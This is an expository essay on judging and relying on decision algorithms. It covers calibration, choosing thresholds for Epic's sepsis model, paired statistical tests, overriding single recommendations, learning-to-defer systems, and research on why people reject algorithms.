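An algorithm is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the cases it gives a 30% probability turn out positive. Calibration is different from ranking cases by risk. An algorithm that gave every patient at Mass General Brigham a 2.9% chance of sepsis, the overall rate there, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which patients are at higher risk. If an algorithm instead doubled every patient's true probability, it would rank them perfectly, but anyone who took its numbers literally would overestimate the risk.

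Epic's scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Staff could easily misread the scores as percentages, as happened with the child-welfare scores in Illinois. However high the researchers set the threshold, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. When they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about five percentage points, which is larger than the overall rate of sepsis. Poor calibration alone is a weak reason to abandon an algorithm, because a hospital can group its past cases by score, count how many in each group had sepsis and use those rates instead.

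With usable probabilities, a decision maker can work out when to act. Acting on a case pays if the harm she expects to prevent is greater than the harm of a false alarm, and this gives the threshold:

act if the probability is above (harm of a false alarm) / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as bad as checking a healthy patient, she should check everyone with a risk above 1/20, or 5%. By the research definition, 11.4% of the patients flagged at Mass General Brigham had sepsis, so checking them was worthwhile on average. By the public health definition, only 5.9% had it, so checking them was barely worthwhile. Patients just above the alert threshold are less likely to have sepsis than the average flagged patient, so the hospital might still do better with a higher threshold.

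Hospitals can't safely copy a threshold from each other. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the scored cases at Michigan, while Emory caught the same share with a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply to the 2021 study, which was that a higher threshold would suit senior doctors and nurses. This was a fair point about false alarms, and a team getting too many alerts should try a higher threshold before it gives up on a model. But raising the threshold could only have added to the 67% of cases that the model missed, and no threshold can correct a model that ranks patients poorly.

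### Scoring both on the same cases

An algorithm's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is better than the alternative or adds anything to it. In the Michigan study, the first version of the sepsis model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but clinicians gave 660 of those 843 antibiotics in time. An alert could have made a clear difference for the other 183, about one for every 38 patients the model flagged, with or without sepsis.

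The second version seems to add more. Wong and colleagues scored it using only predictions made before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, and the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients it identified, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians reacted, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues found no loss in performance when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures and used the research definition. When they instead made the cutoff the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they begin to worry about sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore still come from the doctors' own suspicions. Neither study measured whether patients did better because of the alerts.

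The decision maker and the algorithm should be tested on the same cases, because otherwise one of them may get easier ones. Suppose the algorithm errs on 5% of easy cases and 35% of hard ones, while the decision maker errs on 10% and 50%. If she handles the easy cases herself and consults the algorithm only when she is stuck, she will see herself err 10% of the time and the algorithm 35%, and she may well abandon it even though it is more accurate on both kinds of case.

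Using the same cases for the decision maker and the algorithm also shortens the test. For example, the test could use 100 cases in which each answered without seeing the other's answer.

| | Decision maker right | Decision maker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right** | 60 | 15 |
| **Algorithm wrong** | 10 | 15 |

Of 100 cases, the algorithm was right in 75 and the decision maker in 70. They were both right or both wrong in 75 cases, which don't help to choose between them. In the other 25, only the algorithm was right 15 times and only the decision maker 10 times. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, checks whether this split is more uneven than tosses of a fair coin would produce. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. Here that gives (15 − 10)² / 25 = 1, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

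Zarathu, a company that works on medical statistics, publishes a formula by Connor (1987) for the number of cases such a test needs:

n = [(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)) / g]²

Here d is the share of cases in which exactly one of the algorithm and the human is right, and g is the difference in accuracy between them. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size). If only the algorithm is right in 15% of cases and only the human in 10%, then d is 0.25, g is 0.05, and the test needs about 780 cases. If the shares are 25% and 5%, it needs about 57. If the algorithm and the human were tested on separate cases, detecting a difference between 75% and 70% accuracy would take about 1,250 cases each.

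*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that two cautious variants of the test, the exact conditional test and the one with a continuity correction, have considerably less power than the standard version, so they need more cases. Someone with a fixed number of cases can instead calculate the chance of detecting a given difference, for instance with Stata's *power pairedproportions*. With 200 cases, the chance of detecting the five-point difference is only about 29%, so a nonsignificant result would provide very little evidence and would not show that the two are equally good.

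The five-point difference takes nearly 14 times as many cases to detect as the 20-point one, but a wrong choice adds only one error in 20 decisions instead of one in five. A decision maker with 200 decisions left would make about ten extra errors by choosing wrongly, and she would run out of decisions long before the test was over. She can reasonably go with whichever has the better record so far, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because the choice depends on expected losses. For a hospital group with 100,000 decisions a year, the same difference means 5,000 extra errors a year, but the group can collect the 780 cases it needs in only three days. Finding out the right answer in each case may take much longer, and this is often the main obstacle.

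### People misjudge their own skill

Few people keep a record of their own decisions, so they have to guess how good those decisions are. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) studied how people use an algorithm's advice when they know their own accuracy. In 2020 they asked 288 students at Osaka University to look at a year of a company's share prices and forecast the price 30 days later. The students then saw the forecast of an algorithm that had learned from past share prices, and could change their own. Some had a good algorithm and were told its average error was 4.9%, while others had a bad one and were told its error was 18.4%. Part of each group first practised on ten shares and learned their own average error, which was about 8%.

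Without practice, the students moved 0.52 of the way to the good algorithm's forecast and 0.47 of the way to the bad one's, by the same measure as the weight of advice, and the difference was not significant. An error of 18.4% apparently meant little to people who had no idea how large their own would be. With practice, the weight on the bad algorithm fell to 0.17. The weight on the good one also fell, to 0.44, although the students had just learned that it was better than they were. This drop could have been chance, but in a second task, where they had to choose one forecast or the other, practice significantly reduced how often they chose the good algorithm, from 62% to 48% of the time. Tse and colleagues infer that the students gained confidence because they did better than they had expected.

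Even after practice, students with the bad algorithm would have done better to ignore it. In the second task, their first forecasts were off by an average of 6.6% and their final ones by 7.8%. Giving some weight to a weaker adviser can make sense in other cases, because two people's errors partly cancel out when averaged.

Unlike the Osaka students, some people overrate themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI system. Participants who overestimated their own performance followed the AI too little. After a tutorial showed participants the correct answers and explained their mistakes, they judged their own performance much more accurately. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately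 and did worse. He and colleagues suspect that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI.

In both experiments, learning about their own skill led some people to rely less on an algorithm that deserved more weight. One possible remedy is to also show people the algorithm's record on the same cases. Tse and colleagues tried this with two further groups, who saw their own errors and the algorithm's side by side after practice. When these students had to choose one forecast, they chose the good algorithm 55% of the time and the bad one 28%, each slightly more often than students who had seen only their own errors. When they could adjust freely, seeing the algorithm's errors as well made hardly any difference.

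The side-by-side figures also showed that the stated errors poorly predicted the algorithms' errors on the practice shares. The good algorithm was off by 5.9% rather than the stated 4.9%, and the bad one by 10.1% rather than 18.4%. The stated figures were accurate for the much larger set of shares they came from. A student who relied on them would have thought the bad algorithm's error was more than twice her own, when it was only about a quarter larger.

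Because people are unreliable judges of their own skill, a decision maker should write down her answer before she sees the algorithm's and score both later. Ten cases, as in Osaka, are enough to correct an estimate of her error rate that is far off, but far too few to detect a small difference between her accuracy and the algorithm's.

### When the algorithm changes

A test result applies to the version tested. A hospital that dropped Epic's sepsis model after reading the Michigan study may have been right about the first version, but it had learned little about the second, which came out a year later. Outdated verdicts can also keep a poor algorithm in use. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the first version, although Wong and colleagues found the second better at every site and threshold.

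Judgments about language models go out of date faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress, mainly on software tasks, by a model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A programmer who gave up on a coding assistant last winter because it could not finish an hour's work therefore has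 very weak evidence about this winter's model.

Progress has been slower where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. He compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks, and the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Both points are reasons to test a new model on one's own work rather than assume that it will fail as the old one did.

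The running example shows how much an old verdict should count after an algorithm changes. After three errors in a row, the decision maker thought there was a one-in-three chance that the algorithm was good. Suppose the supplier then replaces it, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the new version is just as good or bad as the old one, and a 50% chance that it is a fresh start with the original 80% chance of being good. The chance that the new version is good is then halfway between 33% and 80%, or about 57%, and its expected error rate is 28.7%. This is slightly below her own 30%, so she should go back to using it, or at least start recording its advice again. A good verdict should also count for less after a replacement. If she had been sure that the old version was good, she would now be only 90% sure that the new one is.

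Some of what a decision maker learned about the old version will still apply to a new one. If a hospital's laboratory is slow, a new sepsis model that needs a blood count will be missing the same data. In Illinois, a better model would still have had no information about siblings, because the files didn't contain any. A decision maker who writes down why an algorithm failed can tell whether a replacement might fix the problem. The relative harm of misses and false alarms usually stays the same too, and so does the comparator's record, unless the staff or the cases have changed.

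It also helps to keep the cases from the first test, along with the human's answers and the outcomes. She can then test a new version on them much faster than running a fresh trial, but she must make sure nobody has used them to train it. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on patients from the first five months of 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024, so it could not have learned the answers in advance.

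## When to override a single recommendation

Even after a hospital has tested a sepsis model on thousands of its own patients and found that it suits them, the score can be plainly wrong for a particular patient. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with formulas, gave the standard example. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should override the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

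Even a well-built formula can miss the broken leg. Few people break a leg on any given day, so the data behind the formula may not include a single case, and nobody could have estimated the effect from them. The observer doesn't need data because the effect is large and obvious. A caseworker who raises a low risk score because the child is only a year old has less justification, since she is counting the child's age twice if the model already uses it. In Illinois, by contrast, a caseworker who had met the siblings missing from the two children's files had information that the model lacked.

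### The override condition

Suppose an algorithm is right in 90% of ordinary cases but only 40% of exceptional ones, and the decision maker is right in 70% of both. When she goes with her own judgment in an exceptional case, her chance of being right rises by 30 percentage points. When she does so in an ordinary case that she has mistaken for an exceptional one, it falls by 20. If p is the share of her flagged cases that really are exceptional, overriding the algorithm in those cases pays when

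30 × p > 20 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 40%. In general:

override if p is above (loss in an ordinary case) / (loss in an ordinary case + gain in an exceptional case)

A 40% threshold can be hard to beat because exceptional cases are usually rare. Suppose they make up 50 of every 1,000 cases and the decision maker spots 40 of them. If she also flags 10% of the 950 ordinary cases, she has 40 true exceptions and 95 false ones, so p is about 30% and she would do better never to override.

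| What the decision maker overrides | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 875 |
| All 50 exceptional cases and no others | 890 |
| 40 exceptional and 19 ordinary cases | 883 |
| 40 exceptional and 95 ordinary cases | 868 |
| Every case in which she disagrees | 700 |

Perfect use of overrides would add 15 correct decisions per 1,000, while overriding at every disagreement would lose 175. Overrides help only if the decision-maker wrongly flags no more than about 6% of ordinary cases. If only 10 cases in 1,000 were exceptional and she still spotted 80% of them, the limit would be about 1%.

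The threshold also depends on how often she is right in the exceptional cases. If she is right in 95% of them, as she might be with a broken leg, she gains 55 points and the threshold falls to 27%. But unusual cases are often hard for people too. If she is right in only half of them, she gains 10 points and needs two thirds of her flagged cases to be exceptional.

When some errors do more harm than others, the person deciding should compare expected harm instead of accuracy. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alert and a nurse is 90% sure that the patient doesn't have sepsis. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as checking a patient who doesn't have it, a check is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5%. This patient's risk is 10%, so the nurse should check even though she is probably right.

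### Why people see too many exceptions

To a decision maker, an ordinary disagreement with the algorithm can feel just like an exception. Suppose that each case in the example has only two possible answers, and that she and the algorithm err independently within each kind of case. They will disagree in about 350 of every 1,000 cases. Only 27 of the 350 are exceptional, and she is right in about 88 of the 350. But the recommendation looks wrong to her in all 350, so she needs a reason beyond the disagreement itself to justify an override.

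Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions responded too little to the AI when it was confident, more because they overrated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI. If the same is true elsewhere, publishing an algorithm's accuracy will address only the smaller of these two errors.

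People can also misjudge how much of their information the algorithm lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision maker who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. One possible error is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. For example, a doctor and a sepsis model may both rely on the patient's temperature and blood pressure. If the doctor treats her own reading of those numbers as a separate opinion, she will be too confident when the model's prediction matches hers, and when it differs she may argue against it using facts the model already included.

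People may not reliably recognize the cases where they should override an algorithm. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin found people relying on a model more in cases unlike its training data, where it performed worse. Perhaps unfamiliar cases also make people doubt themselves and lean on whatever advice they have. The same paper describes work by Liu and colleagues, who thought a person and an AI together were more likely to outperform either alone in such cases because the AI does worse there. People may therefore be overriding the algorithm too often where it performs well and too seldom where they could help most.

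### Information the algorithm lacks

Experts often know something useful that an algorithm doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions, on average, did not. A radiologist who has both still needs a way to combine them, and the most natural way works poorly.

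In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe naive advice weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's. They use much the same weights in every case, whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 notebooks in each of two weeks, and the manager forecasts 140 both times. In the first week she is just optimistic. In the second she knows that a school is about to buy 40 more than usual. The best forecasts are 100 for the first week and 140 for the second, because only in the second does she have information the algorithm lacks. If she gives the two forecasts equal weight each week, she orders 120 both times, which is 20 too many in the first week and 20 too few in the second.

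Her weight of advice, as usually measured, is 0.5 in both weeks. It should have been 1 in the first week and 0 in the second, which also average 0.5, so a study that reported only her average would not show that she misused the algorithm both times.

Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem, as one can see by splitting her disagreement with the algorithm into two parts. If w is the weight she puts on her own forecast, then

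final forecast = algorithm's forecast + w × (her disagreement about shared information) + w × (effect of her private information)

When the algorithm handles the shared information better than she does, she should drop the middle term and count the last one in full. A single weight can't do both, because a w low enough to exclude her optimism also discards what she knows about the school.

To test for this habit, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend towards constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a prediction. That cut the error by 25%. It makes sense that this would help even with a black box. A manager who knows that the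 algorithm has no data on school orders can tell that its prediction doesn't account for the order, and one who sees "month" on the list knows not to raise the prediction for the start of term.

In a third experiment, people were told not to average but to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, and the error fell by 34%. In the shop, the manager would start from 100, consider what she knows that isn't in the algorithm's data, and add nothing in the first week and 40 in the second. She wouldn't need to make a complete forecast. This seems better than asking people to "use their judgment", though a real manager must also work out whether a rumour about a school order is true and how much to add for it.

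### Warnings about unusual cases

Software can help people find exceptions by comparing each new case with the algorithm's training data. It can warn them, for example, if a patient is 97 and nobody in the data was over 80. The algorithm's prediction for such an outlier is an extrapolation, so people should usually be more willing to adjust it.

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Warnings and Endorsements*, found that people adjust recommendations by too similar an amount for inliers and outliers. In an online experiment, participants who saw a mix of the two deviated from the best possible predictions by 143% to 176% more, on average, than participants who saw only one kind. The main difficulty therefore seems to have been telling inliers from outliers and changing behaviour from one case to the next. This is the same weakness as naive advice weighting, except that here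 people vary the size of their adjustment too little.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a warning when a case's features were outliers, or an endorsement when they were inliers. The warning cut the deviation by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%, so organisations that install only warnings give up a good part of the benefit. The endorsement bears directly on the override condition, because a decision maker with a 10% rate of false exceptions needs a reason to leave ordinary cases alone.

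Any such system has to draw a line between usual and unusual, and many cases fall close to it. A third experiment used "fringeliers", cases with features just outside the range of the training data, and the messages still helped. The software can only check the features it has, which is a harder problem. The man with the broken leg has the same age, job and taste in films as he had last week, so a system that compares recorded features would endorse the prediction that he will go to the cinema. People who receive endorsements should know that "this case looks normal" refers only to the data on file.

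### When the algorithm gives no advice

An algorithm can also abstain, giving no recommendation when it is uncertain or when its advice is unlikely to help. This changes how often the decision maker should override its remaining recommendations. Suppose the algorithm in the running example abstains in 30 of the 50 exceptional cases. She might spot 16 of the 20 that remain, so her overrides would do more harm than good if she wrongly flagged more than about 24 ordinary cases, down from 60. If she keeps overriding as often as before, she may lose much of the benefit of the abstentions.

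*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's abstention affects people's response to its later advice. In an online experiment, 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. Every problem had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

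For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of problems three to six. The other group always received advice, and on two of problems three to six the AI recommended the good option that the person had not chosen. On the last two problems, the AI gave both groups the same kind of advice, always recommending a good option, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

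| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **People who rated their financial skill highly** | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The two groups responded differently to abstention, and the difference between them was statistically significant, though the fall among everyone else was not significant by itself. People's responses depended on how skilled they thought they were. Their actual accuracy on the problems made no detectable difference.

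Abstention seems to have preserved the self-rated experts' willingness to take advice more than it raised it. Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often these people accepted advice on problems where they had first chosen a poor option. Before any abstention, the rate was 60.6% in one group and 56.7% in the other. Afterwards, it was 67.2% with the AI that abstained and 41.4% with the one that always advised. All the advice was sound, so bad recommendations can't explain the drop. However, the comparison rests on 182 decisions, and the drop was only marginally significant.

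The researchers' explanation is that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing recommendations against their own opinions. Self-rated experts did report about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, while other participants reported no change. But by the researchers' own estimate, the lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance rose, so something else must explain most of the increase. The group whose AI never abstained had twice seen it recommend swapping one good option for another, and irritation at this may have made experts in that group less willing to accept later advice. Wolczynski and colleagues checked for this and found that experts who had met more disagreement did not accept less advice later, but with so few experts in the group, they could have missed an effect.

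There is some evidence that accepting more advice led to better decisions. The rise in acceptance among self-rated experts was clearest where their first choice had been poor, and an exploratory analysis found that abstention had a more positive effect on their final accuracy than on everyone else's. The experimenters chose the abstentions at random, but told participants that the AI would advise when its input was judged to be beneficial. A real system that abstained in its weakest cases should give better advice in the rest, which might increase the benefit. It would also leave people without advice on the hardest problems, where those who rate their own skill lowest may want it most.

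### Systems that pass cases to a person

When an algorithm abstains, the decision stays with someone who was going to make it anyway. In other systems, the algorithm decides most cases itself and refers the rest to a person. The simplest rule is to refer any case in which the algorithm's confidence is below a set level, regardless of the person's skill. But if the algorithm has a 60% chance of being right about a case and the person has a 55% chance, referring it makes an error more likely and takes up the person's time.

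A method called learning to defer tries to correct this. Developers train the system on past cases, using the correct answers and the person's decisions, so that it can estimate from a case's features whether the person or the algorithm is more likely to be right. It then passes the person the cases in which they have the better chance. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a version that learns how to route cases and how to decide them together. The algorithm can then focus on cases that people handle badly, even if this makes it less accurate on the cases they will handle. The framework also covers teams whose members have different strengths, and it can pass humans new cases that differ from the training data.

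The training data are the main obstacle to learning to defer. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) that the method has several requirements that are often unfeasible, such as human predictions for every case and correct answers that don't depend on those same humans. The Toronto kidney trial lacked such independent answers because it took the clinicians' decisions to operate as correct. A system trained on those answers would learn that the clinicians were hardly ever wrong and would pass them nearly every case.

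When a person must make every final decision, as in much of medicine, the system can only choose when to advise her. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, train an algorithm for this purpose by minimising a loss that they add up over all the training cases:

loss = (probability that she accepts the advice) × (1 if the resulting decision is wrong) + (cost of reconciling) × (1 if the advice contradicts her)

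The first term makes bad advice matter less when she would reject it anyway. The second penalizes the system for the time she spends on each recommendation that contradicts her own view. The finished system, TeamRules, gives advice only when one of its rules covers the case and she is at least 50% likely to accept. It did better than comparable rule-based methods on three real and two synthetic datasets, but the humans were simulated. The acceptance rule also has a drawback. People are least likely to accept advice when they are confident, and sometimes they are confident and wrong. The system would then withhold a correct recommendation from the person who most needed it.

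For fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring calculated that the best policy is to let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and give the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. This strongly favors dividing the work wherever an algorithm's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because it removes most chances to override the algorithm by mistake. The argument is weaker where people often know things that aren't in the data. In the cinema case, a confident algorithm would decide by itself, and the observer who knew about the broken leg would have no chance to correct it.

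## Why people reject algorithms they have never tried

Many people reject an algorithm before it has advised them on anything, so they haven't seen it make any errors. That can be sensible. In the running example, a decision maker who thought there was only a 20% chance that the algorithm was good was right not to follow it yet, though she had good reason to test it.

Whether it is premature to reject an untried algorithm depends largely on the person's motive. Some motives depend on how well the algorithm fits the person's cases and goals, and would weaken if it fit better. Others would be just as strong however well it performed, so no test would remove them.

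### How strongly people prefer humans

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants. They found an average effect of −0.21, measured as Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual responses vary, and a negative d means that people preferred the human. If people rate financial advisers on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of −0.21 means that they rate an AI adviser about 0.3 points lower than a human one. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. By the usual benchmarks, 0.2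 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People responded worst to robots and better to AI assistants and plain algorithms. They were also more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. This aversion has faded over time and is close to zero in the most recent studies. It is also smaller in more realistic experiments, so older studies in artificial settings probably exaggerate how much people resist AI today.

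Algorithm aversion has not faded everywhere. Across 16 experiments with 27,491 people, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that people consistently thought less of a piece of creative writing when they believed an AI had helped produce it (listed in Lewis, 2026, *Selling Advice*).

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why people welcome AI for some tasks and resist it for others. Their meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task compared with humans, and how much the task called for a personal approach. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach, as in forecasting a product's sales. The table gives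 results from a version of the analysis that splits the tasks at the median of each rating. The last column converts d in the same way as above.

| AI's apparent capability | Need for personal treatment | Average d | Chance that a response to AI is more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +0.20 | 56% |
| High | High | −0.36 | 40% |
| Low | High | −0.40 | 39% |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | 31% |

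People mildly preferred AI when both conditions were met and were averse to it when either one failed. The signs stayed the same when the researchers removed eight outliers or left out the weaker studies, though removing the outliers shrank the last figure to −0.47. They also replaced one or both ratings with how analytical or emotional each task was, but none of these combinations predicted when people would prefer AI.

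The framework predicts average reactions better than reactions in a single setting. Even among tasks that met both conditions, results varied so much that roughly three settings in ten would be expected to show some aversion. The included articles date from 2000 to 2022 and tested robots, formulas and earlier kinds of machine learning, so they have little bearing on today's language models. Because coders, rather than participants, rated the tasks, the study shows which tasks people resist AI for, but not what any participant was thinking.

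### Beliefs about what algorithms can do

Doubt about an algorithm's ability is the motive for rejection most likely to reflect whether the algorithm fits the task. A person with no test results must start from a general impression, and "AI is bad at this sort of thing" may be the best she has. But that impression can be out of date or too broad. In MIT Sloan's example, AI has diagnosed skin cancer at least as well as people, but patients are still reluctant to rely on it.

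Evidence can change such beliefs. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people felt more positive about an AI's ethical advice once they saw how good it could be. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people choosing between pieces of advice picked the AI-generated one 57% of the time. Ethical advice can't be scored against an outcome, so this result shows only that people liked the advice. Still, someone who refuses AI advice on principle may reject advice she would otherwise have chosen.

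Experts can have more specific doubts. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes people who evaluated possible investments with AI advice. When the AI recommended investing, its advice had no significant effect on their evaluations. They thought that correctly reaching this conclusion required tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down, and that AI could not use such knowledge effectively. The recommendation instead prompted them to assess the investment themselves using tacit criteria, and they often came to disagree with it. They did not show this asymmetry with human advice.

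Meehl's observer, who knows about a broken leg that the formula doesn't include, reasons this way. The reasoning is a good guide to whether the AI fits if the experts have useful information that the AI lacks. They could check this with Alur and colleagues' test for knowledge that isn't in the recorded data.

The wish for personal treatment is harder to classify. A patient may fear that an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about her, and she is right if its data lacks the relevant facts. But people seem to apply this worry to whole categories of task, whether or not anything is missing. They may also want a person's attention, which a more accurate algorithm wouldn't provide. MIT Sloan adds that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as an impersonal job that AI does better, while the applicants find it very personal. An algorithm could therefore fit the recruiter's goals but not the applicants'.

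A human presence sometimes reassures people without improving the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues studied this with one of Germany's largest savings banks in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025). HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025) explains that the advice was more persuasive because customers felt more comfortable with their decisions when a human was involved. Yang and colleagues found that human involvement was largely a peripheral cue, which makes advice more appealing without bearing on its content. A customer who rejects the same advice because no human is involved is therefore responding to something that shows little about its quality.

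### Higher stakes

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that people chose less carefully when more was at stake, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In 2020 they asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide its service. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Each student received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost a student €0.40 on average.

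Everyone faced the same odds and payments, and only the story differed. Students who chose the algorithm drew a card from a pack in which seven of the ten cards won, while those who chose the experts drew from a pack in which six of the ten won. Doubts about whether the algorithm was better should have made no difference.

| Service | Number of students | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Graver consequences:** driving, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files | 71 | 49.3% |
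| **Milder consequences:** matchmaking, choosing recipes, forecasting the weather | 72 | 29.2% |

A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). The share choosing the algorithm also fell by about four percentage points for each extra point in the students' own ratings of gravity, on a scale from 0 to 10.

If a failure does the same damage whether a doctor or the algorithm causes it, higher stakes are a reason to choose the algorithm. In 1,000 scans, the program would fail 300 times and the doctors 400, and the 100 extra failures matter more for tumours than for recipes. The doctors would be the better choice only if the program's failures did, on average, over a third more damage than theirs. This could happen if, for instance, doctors tend to miss small tumours and the program sometimes misses large ones. But anyone who rejects the program for this reason should be able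 to explain why its failures are worse.

The experiment is a weak guide to what people would do with real lives at stake. No patients or defendants depended on the outcome, and a student who thought machines shouldn't judge criminal cases could act on that view at a cost of €0.40. The stories also differed in more than their stakes. Weather forecasting, for example, is already largely automated, and Filiz and colleagues found some sign that students were more willing to use algorithms for tasks that already rely on them. They acknowledge that a better test would vary the stakes within a single task, such as reading scans for mild and for life-threatening conditions. They also cite a study by Renier and colleagues in which the gravity of an algorithm's error did not affect how strongly people demanded that the algorithm be improved.

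### Fear of looking replaceable

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows how a worker can have a good reason to reject advice from an algorithm he knows is better than he is, without anyone making a mistake in reasoning.

In his model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. The worker is equally likely to be high-skilled or low-skilled, and only he knows which. The algorithm is more accurate than a low-skilled worker and less accurate than a high-skilled one. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's forecast and finally the outcome, and then estimates the probability that the worker is high-skilled. The worker wants this estimate to be as high as possible, perhaps because his wage depends on it.

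Suppose low-skilled workers are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 70% and high-skilled workers 80%. Without the algorithm, the manager can judge workers only by their results. A correct forecast raises the chance that the worker is high-skilled from 50% to 57%, and a wrong one lowers it to 33%. A worker therefore helps his reputation most by reporting what he thinks.

Once the firm has the algorithm, it would like low-skilled workers to copy it and high-skilled workers to use their own judgment. Accuracy would then average 75%. But if workers did this, only high-skilled ones would contradict the algorithm, so a manager who saw a worker do so would be certain he was high-skilled. If he agreed with it, she would put the chance that he was high-skilled at only 38% on average. The arrangement would therefore not last, because every low-skilled worker would start contradicting the algorithm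 to look high-skilled.

Low-skilled workers would also be making a mistake if they overrode the algorithm every time they disagreed with it. Both kinds of worker would then override equally often when they disagreed, so in this symmetrical model overriding would earn no extra credit once the manager knew the result. Low-skilled workers would do more for their reputations by following the algorithm, because it is right more often than they are.

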